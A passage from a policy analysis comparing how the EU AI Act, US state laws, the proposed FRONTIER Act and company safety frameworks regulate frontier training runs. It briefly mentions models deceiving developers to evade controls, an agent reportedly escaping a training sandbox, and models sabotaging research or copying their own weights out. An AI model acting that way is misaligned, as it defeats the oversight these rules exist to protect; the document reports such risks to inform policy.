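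The most demanding work comes shortly before release, when the developer must complete a full risk assessment and normally bring in outside evaluators. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model, almost as long as the example run.

The Commission expects companies that haven't signed the Code to explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. It warns that these companies may receive more requests for information.

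Fines under the AI Act can reach 3 percent of a model developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum is €150 million, roughly the cost of the example run. The European Commission does not seem to have announced a fine since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

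Not having a framework could therefore be expensive in Europe, but the Act does not ban companies from starting training without one. The voluntary Code comes closest to a ban. Its signatories promise to continue development only while the risk is acceptable under their own criteria.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Training is part of that life, but the threshold refers to compute already used, so the duty seems to begin when a training run passes the threshold rather than before the run starts.

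### California

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a framework, but sets no deadline tied to training. A company that has trained frontier models before should already have a framework in force when it starts its next training run.

Under SB 53, a company with revenue above $500 million becomes a large frontier developer on the first day of its first frontier training run. The framework duty includes no grace period, so the company has to write its framework before that day to comply. SB 53 therefore comes close to making a framework a precondition for training at such companies, though perhaps no one intended this.

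The framework can contain almost nothing about training, though. SB 53 requires the company to describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally, but does not require a similar review before the decision to train. A company could comply with a framework that has no rule about when to start, pause or stop a training run.

Security is the most important part of the framework during training. The framework must describe how the company protects "unreleased model weights", including checkpoints saved during a run, from modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. Even in the first week of training, California can seek a fine if staff break the company's published rules on copying weights.

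Incident reporting requirements are fairly weak during a training run. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if someone stole a half-trained model, the developer would not have to tell the state until the theft had hurt someone. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can be reportable even if nobody is injured, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

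The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use may not cover a training run. Using a checkpoint to write software is presumably internal use, but training alone is a less obvious case, since nobody is using the model yet. A summary could also arrive long after a five-week run had finished.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, and a large developer must include a summary of its risk assessments.

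The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would pay for five hours of chip time in the example run. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller ones have the same duty to report incidents but face no fine under it for failing to do so.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to adopt a written safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before deploying a frontier model. It also banned deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But developers did not have to meet the main duties until deployment, so an established developer could have trained the model first and written the protocol afterwards.

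The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows SB 53. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million.

New York is still somewhat stricter than California. According to Kodama and Chen, it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A developer that discovered an incident on the first day of the example run could wait until training was 43 percent complete to tell California, but would have to tell New York by the time it was 9 percent complete. However, New York has no special protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

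Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines, but Davis Wright Tremaine explains that its disclosure and whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, a year before its framework and audit duties. Large developers must identify their owners in a disclosure statement, which they must renew every year and whenever the information changes materially. During 2027, Illinois will therefore know who owns a company training a frontier model, but won't be able to demand the company's framework.

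This delay may not matter much in practice, because the largest developers already need a framework in California. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard. All three would allow a developer to comply by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as substantially equivalent. For Illinois, the federal standard must also require outside audits at least as rigorous as those the state requires.

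The laws are similar partly because of which bills were enacted. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. SB 1047, which would have set preconditions for training, was among the bills that failed.

### Registration under the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes it as a broad proposal that also covered other subjects, including workforce development and AI literacy. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a cosponsor, which concentrates on frontier models.

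Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large frontier developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. The bill defines a frontier model in the past tense, but a court would probably read the ban to include training, because "develop" would mean very little if the ban applied only to finished models.

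The condition is strict in form but requires almost no information about safety. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three points of contact. It doesn't cover the planned model, the cluster or the safeguards, so a company with no security could file a valid statement. The contacts are still useful, because an official who wants a training run stopped needs to know whom to call.

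The specific penalty for training without a statement is $10,000 a day. Over the five-week run in the example, that comes to $350,000, or about 0.2 percent of the cost, which a company would hardly notice. An injunction might matter more, because the attorney general could ask a court to enforce any requirement in that section of the bill, presumably by halting the run until the company filed the statement. The same section has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day, although a company would argue that the smaller, more specific one applies instead.

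Registration would begin one year after the bill became law, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large frontier developer, whichever was later. As with the Illinois audit, a newcomer could finish its first training run before the registration duty applied.

### Other duties in the FRONTIER Act

A company must publish its framework by the registration deadline. As in California, the framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but need not explain how it decides whether to train one. The framework must also cover cybersecurity for nonpublic weights, incident response and internal governance.

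This could change without another act of Congress. The bill directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements must cover the subjects listed in the bill, but they can also cover others. The Under Secretary could plausibly require every framework to specify which checkpoints the developer will test and what result would stop the training run.

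Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was seeking to add provisions on containing models to the bill after the Hugging Face break-in. A containment rule would naturally fit into the period before release, since a developer has to build the test environment before putting a model in it.

The bill's incident reporting requirements are stronger than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The theft of half-trained weights might not be covered, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained", and a model still in training does not clearly meet that definition. Changing the wording to "was trained or is being trained" would fix this.

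Members of the public could report incidents too. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee could be fired for using the new reporting channel. That seems a serious weakness before release, when employees may be the only people who know something has gone wrong.

Most violations of the bill's transparency and reporting rules could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that was required to have a framework but lacked one for the whole example run could face up to $35 million in penalties. That is about twice SB 1047's maximum for a first violation, and unlike the SB 1047 penalty, it would not depend on harm or an imminent threat.

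### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power over training allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict work on a frontier model by emergency order. The Secretary must first find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

That finding would be hard to make about a model that nobody has started to train. It would be easier once the developer had a dangerous checkpoint, or if a thief had already broken into the cluster where the run was about to begin. The Secretary could also make a restriction conditional on "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, an order could forbid a company to resume training until it had moved the weights to a secure enclave. This would be a precondition for training, but it would apply to one company after a finding of danger instead of to everyone in advance.

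The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold one and decide within 30 days of the request.
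4. If the Secretary then makes a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order can last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

A provisional order could outlast the five-week run. If the developer could not use the chips for anything else, 45 idle days would cost $216 million, more than the run itself. Even if the order were mistaken, the developer could not challenge it in court before a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. For any other objection, it would have to rely on a hearing run by the department that had ordered the halt.

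Disobeying the order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, about twice what the idle chips cost, and anyone who wilfully violates it could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not escape it by continuing to train the latest checkpoint under another name.

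The bill would protect developers by making this procedure the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosures about catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would override.

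The three areas leave room for a state law on training, because a duty to secure a cluster or build a shutdown mechanism is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. California could arguably still enact the first two duties of SB 1047, although developers would contest this. It could not require developers to publish a protocol about catastrophic risk or to get an outside body's approval before training.

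The limit on state laws also has no delayed start, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin at least a year after enactment. Until then, a large developer might not have to keep a framework under either state or federal law. This depends largely on the word "new", which the bill does not define. If it refers only to obligations created after the federal law, SB 53 would survive, but the sponsor evidently does not intend that. Adding a sentence that keeps the state laws in force until the federal duties begin would close the gap.

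### The Senate talks and the November elections

Senate negotiators have discussed a different approach that resembles SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that AI companies would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of some models, with federal courts involved in the decision.

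A duty about design could apply before training, when a developer chooses its data, methods and security. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the negotiators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. If the secretary could ask at any time, a company might have to defend its precautions before a training run, but if the secretary could ask only about models nearing release, the duty would have little effect on training until something went wrong.

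The negotiators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which version they meant. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, identifies the three senators leading the talks as John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, the chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The proposal would also override state AI laws.

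By the end of September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that there was no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until the session between the election and the new Congress. In October the committee's top Democrat published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

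Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections. They take control in January, when Cruz will lose the chair and Obernolte will be in the minority. The FRONTIER Act has Democratic cosponsors, so it could return in some form if it lapses with the present Congress. The new majority may well want stricter rules, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Stricter rules also might not apply any earlier in development, since the SAFE and MONITOR Acts, which are stricter in other ways, concentrate on testing or approving models before use or release.

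### Conditions for starting a training run

SB 1047 is the only text in the table that would have made safety measures a general condition of starting a training run. The FRONTIER Act also sets a condition, but a company can meet it with documents about itself.

| Text | Before training | During training | At or before release | Condition for starting a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown capability, protocol and responsible senior staff | Follow the protocol | Assess the model and add safeguards. No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes, including safeguards |
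| EU AI Act and Code (in force) | Notify the Commission once the threshold is foreseeable. For signatories, a framework within four more weeks | Security, lighter tests and incident reports | Full risk assessment, normally with outside evaluators | No, although some deadlines often fall before the run |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Nothing specific | Manage risks, apparently once the run passes the threshold | Continue managing risks | No |
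| SB 53 (in force) | No separate duty, but large developers need a framework by the first day | Follow the framework and report incidents | Transparency report | No express condition |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No safeguards specific to a run | Follow the framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Transparency report | No safeguards required |
| Illinois SB 315 (2027 and 2028) | Ownership statement | Whistleblower protection, then a framework from 2028 | Transparency report | No safeguards required |
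| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Registration | Follow the framework, report incidents and obey any emergency order | Transparency report | Yes, but only registration and a fee |
| Senate proposal (no published text) | Possibly a duty of care in design | Possibly proof of reasonable steps on request | Government could block some releases | Not settled |

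## How voluntary frameworks compare with legal duties

A company can set conditions on its own training runs without a law requiring it to. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train models capable of catastrophic harm until it had adequate safeguards, a condition much like the one SB 1047 would have put into law a year later. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026.

### How a voluntary framework works

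In most voluntary frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, sets a capability threshold for it, tests its models against that threshold, and promises certain safeguards if a model reaches it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is typical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, quotes its two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process for a threat without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI promises to have security controls while it develops a High model and safeguards before it deploys one. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during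 development, even if it never plans to release the model.

These promises depend on a test result, so they normally take effect only once training is under way. Suppose the five-week example run will produce a Critical model. SB 1047 would have applied because of the planned compute, so the developer would have needed its safeguards before the first day. Under a framework like OpenAI's, the Critical safeguards become due only when a test shows a checkpoint has reached the threshold, which could be late in the run. Until then, the weights have whatever protection the company already had.

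At an established company, that protection may be quite good because safeguards carry over from one model to the next. Anthropic has promised to maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025, so its next training run will have them from the start. A trigger based on planned compute makes the most difference for a company training its first frontier model, because it has no safeguards to carry over.

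A capability threshold has the clear advantage of measuring the danger more directly. It triggers the full safeguards for a small, efficient model that can help make a weapon, and very few for a large but harmless one.

### The British guidance and the Seoul commitments

Much of SB 1047's approach to the period before training appears earlier in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which the UK government published on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The document recommended risk assessments before development as well as before release, because a dangerous model can cause harm if it leaks or is stolen. Before training a new model, a company would test earlier ones to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. During training, it would test the new model at checkpoints chosen in advance and be prepared to pause the run.

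The guidance also suggested that companies give the government details of a model before training and "justify why the training run does not impose unacceptable risk". The details could include the maximum compute, the data, results from small trial models, predicted dangerous abilities, and testing plans. This suggestion went further than SB 1047, which required developers to publish a protocol but not to justify each run to officials.

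The document also included a useful test of whether a threshold is clear enough: several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached it. But the government described the document as a "potential menu" for companies and did not require any of it.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including, "as appropriate, before and during training". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides when an assessment before training is appropriate. The text does not include the British idea that companies should justify each training run to a government.

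### What the companies promise

Eight of the twelve frameworks in the December 2025 comparison had conditions for halting development. These included the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, but not xAI's. All twelve companies said they might update their frameworks.

OpenAI announced in *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) that it would continue developing a model only if the model's risk score was "high" or below after safeguards. The later version of its framework, published in April 2025, instead requires a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The effect may be similar, but "sufficiently" leaves the company more discretion than a score does. When it published that version, OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

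Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.0 of its framework has levels for misuse, for automating machine learning research, and for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model reaches the first weapons level if it can give groups with low or medium resources help that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale".

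Meta makes the plainest promise of the group, saying "we will stop development" if a model reaches Meta's critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. However, Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta can argue that its own model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

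xAI describes thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize". As of December 2025, it had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development, including training runs.

SB 1047 would have made a set of safeguards a general condition of starting a large training run, but none of these four companies does. If a model developed certain capabilities during training, Google DeepMind and Meta would halt the run, and OpenAI would at least require more safeguards before continuing.

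### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's early policy came much closer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

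The policy also included a way to catch a dangerous model partway through training. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more FLOP, or after six months of post-training improvements. Suppose the last model Anthropic assessed had used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods had not changed since. Anthropic could then work out before training began that the next assessment would be due at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, two-thirds of the way through the example run of 1.2 × 10^26.

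Anthropic loosened the details several times before it dropped the promise itself. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main steps:

- In October 2024 it removed a sixfold safety buffer from its testing method and doubled the time allowed between assessments from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one.
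- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its current security standard had to stop.
- In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, and the promise to pause disappeared.

Some of the earlier changes had good reasons, though each made it easier to continue training. Anthropic found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests, and thought the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

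Anthropic dropped the pause because of competition. It argues that if one developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". One of the people who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, this person accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

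GovAI points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company added regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It had achieved two of those goals by April 2026. Anthropic also changed its promise to protect against leading state hackers, roughly SL4 on RAND's scale, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

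Two promises in the current policy could still delay development. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or will "imminently" develop one, and clearly no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it loses its lead.
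2. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The word "imminently" means that the first promise could apply before a training run starts, which is unusual among current frameworks. But suppose three companies are about to build such models at the same time and one of them has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet the public would most want somebody to slow down in this situation. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

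The argument about competition is reasonable, since a pause by one company may achieve little, but it makes the strength of Anthropic's promise depend on its least careful rival. A law avoids this problem among the companies it covers. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers.

Anthropic's main check before an ordinary run is its Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions about developing models. The risk reports appear every three to six months and cover the company's deployed models, so the example run could start and finish between two reports. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer can propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish a new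 version by the day it takes effect but does not have to give advance notice. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of these documents. It scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores is recorded with quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement.

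Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

| Area | Score from combining the best practices | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

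The gap in governance matters most for a pre-training duty. A company may have a good excuse for not knowing how to measure an untrained model's risk, but it can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit before it has a model. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards fall across the industry.

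The scores measure whether a document contains a promise, not whether the promise is good or the company keeps it. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme that SaferAI helped develop, which borrows from standards that the nuclear power industry has had decades to reach. So 34 percent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what it should. The 54 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because at least one company had already written down each of the stronger promises. Anthropic received its top score before it dropped its commitment to pause.

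### Voluntary and legal rules side by side

| | Voluntary framework | SB 53 (in force) | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Usually a test that shows a dangerous ability | Start of a run intended to pass 10^26 FLOP, at a company with revenue over $500 million | Planned compute and cost, before training |
| Content | Whatever the company chooses | The company's own framework, on subjects the law lists | Eight duties, including security, shutdown and a protocol |
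| Judge | The company's executives or board | The attorney general and the courts | The attorney general, the courts and a yearly auditor |
| Freedom to amend | At any time | At any time, but the company must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | The company could amend its protocol but not its duties |
| Consequence of breach | Bad publicity, and perhaps protests from staff | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines after harm or imminent danger, or an injunction |

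The rules differ less in content than the table might suggest. Companies would probably have based their SB 1047 protocols on their existing frameworks, and some frameworks are more specific than any of the laws. OpenAI's definition of a High model is much easier to test than "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm". The bigger differences are in who can enforce the rules and who can change them.

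Suppose a checkpoint in the third week of the example run scores above the limit at which the company has promised to stop. Under a purely voluntary framework, the board can immediately raise the limit and continue. Under SB 53 it can do the same, provided it acts before anyone breaks the old rule. It then has 30 days to publish the change and its reasons, and the run will be over before that deadline. SB 1047 would also have let the company change its protocol, but the company would still have owed reasonable care to avoid producing a dangerous model. A court could have treated the timing of the change as evidence that the company had not taken that care.

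Voluntary frameworks can work without a court if managers and staff take them seriously. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company described the pause as having "a real competitive cost". A pause of any length is a serious decision at the earlier example's $4.8 million per idle day, but OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume.

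### When a company's promises become enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The company decides most of the framework's content, and the state can fine the company for not following it. Singer and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own practices while government bodies check their claims and gather evidence for future policy.

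OpenAI responded to legal duties by releasing a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European code. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". CIO Dive reported that it covers cyber offence, risk management and incident response, among other subjects. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach and, OpenAI says, includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

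California can therefore most easily enforce the narrower document, the legal framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, the state would struggle to treat that as a breach of the legal framework. It might instead rely on SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a company that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind has probably not made a false statement.

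Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, including threats to human existence, instead of the law's definition. Keeping the documents separate makes sense because a policy written for engineers can become hard to use if it also has to satisfy several legislatures. It also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises where regulators have less power over them.

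Holding companies to their own frameworks rewards vagueness to some extent. A company that promised to test checkpoints "as appropriate" can skip a test, whereas a company with a fixed schedule would clearly violate its framework by doing so. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, so the vaguer company would have ample room to dispute an alleged violation in court.

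The fines alone are too small to explain much vagueness. If a company makes 20 precise promises and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a year, it should expect one violation a year on average. The fine for that violation would be at most $1 million, or 0.6 percent of the cost of the example run. Bad publicity, legal fees and the chance of an investigation probably matter more to the company's lawyers.

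The timing does not suggest that SB 53 caused companies to weaken their promises either. Anthropic made its first three rounds of changes before the law existed. It dropped its pause commitment about eight weeks after the law took effect in January 2026, but it cited competition as the reason and was already keeping its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. SB 53 may discourage companies from adding precise promises more than it leads them to remove old ones, but outsiders would find that effect very hard to detect.

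Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring some precise content. The European code already does this with its measurable risk tiers. A California rule could do the same for the timing of checkpoint tests, while letting companies choose the tests. Every large developer would then have a precise promise to keep, so a careful developer would not take on more legal risk than its rivals by making one.

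### A limit on training loss

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of voluntary rule that could apply during training. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and which Pachocki expects to become less reliable.

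OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. It proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would need proof of adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that the rules should be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Anthropic made a similar argument for dropping its pause.

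Loss suits the training stage because a developer can measure it continuously, with little extra compute, and without first turning the model into a useful assistant. The developer can also forecast the loss before the run. On the invented scaling curve from earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP reaches a loss of 0.86 and one of 10^26 reaches 0.82. If the industry set a limit of 0.84, the developer could calculate that a run of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP would reach it, and that the larger run would therefore break the rule.

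A limit on loss also accounts for better data and methods, which a compute threshold does not. A developer that found a much more efficient way to train would reach the limit with fewer operations, as it should. However, the developer would be less certain in advance whether a run would reach the limit, because the forecast may be wrong, so it would have to monitor the loss during the run and be ready to stop.

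The limit could matter soon. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate calculated by Cotra and Denain, OpenAI would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities to begin at 0.70. Nobody has given a date for the monitoring milestone.

Developers would need to measure loss the same way before they could share a limit on it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 910. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss is 0.70 per token. If the other divides it into 1,750, its model's loss is 0.52 per token. Under a limit of 0.70, the second model would appear to be far past the limit when the first had only just reached it.

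Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that. The companies would also have to use the same test passages and keep them out of everyone's training data. The simplest solution would be for an outside body to hold the passages and run the measurements. It could also check the industry's compliance.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could, for instance, end pre-training just short of the limit and save some of its best data for a later stage, whose effect would not show up in the base model's loss.

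Some evidence suggests that a limit would slow progress substantially without stopping it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on a general index of ability rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held at the frontier, two years of progress under a fixed limit would roughly equal one year without it. The limit could slow progress less than this, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more money and effort into everything else.

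Loss is therefore a poor limit on its own but a fairly good one when combined with tests of the finished model. Pachocki's wording allows for this combination, since he also refers to "other measurements". Kaplan's objection applies mainly to a rule that regulates only pre-training.

The larger gap is in enforcement. As Constantin notes, Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on their post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the idea but accurate about the proposal as it stands, because a limit without a number cannot stop a training run.

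OpenAI could set a numerical limit on loss without waiting for its rivals. If it wrote the limit into its Frontier Governance Framework, along with the monitoring milestone that would lift it, California could fine the company for training past the limit, but by no more than $1 million. OpenAI could also amend the framework before it reached the limit, though it would have to publish the change and explain it.

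## Arguments for and against duties that begin before training

Companies can rewrite their own limits in the middle of a training run, which is one reason to want a law instead. The full case for a legal duty that begins before training has four premises:

1. Serious harm can happen before a developer releases a model.
2. Some safeguards are impossible, or much more expensive, to add once training has begun.
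3. Developers will not do enough unprompted, because other people bear much of the harm and rivals are racing them.
4. A law can say in advance what is enough.

The case for duties before training depends on all four claims. If every safeguard were just as easy to add later, for example, a developer could wait until it had a model to test.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, backed it too. The June 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection begins with an open letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

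The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI also opposed it and argued that Congress should set such rules. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought it would hurt academic and open-source research. Anthropic's position was between support and opposition, and became more favourable after the August amendments.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities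 are developing.

He also agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and thought a California-only law might be justified. He did not expressly object to duties that start before training. But his last two complaints count against such duties, because an untrained model has no users and there is no direct evidence of what it can do.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that it mostly required a company to have a policy, tell people what it was, and follow it. That describes the protocol fairly but understates the duties of reasonable care, which a company could have breached while following its policy perfectly.

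### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the basic argument that a powerful AI model can harm the public while still inside the company. Someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or the model can pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. By contrast, cars and toys mainly endanger the customer, so testing them just before sale makes sense. METR points out that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens need strong security long before they have a product.

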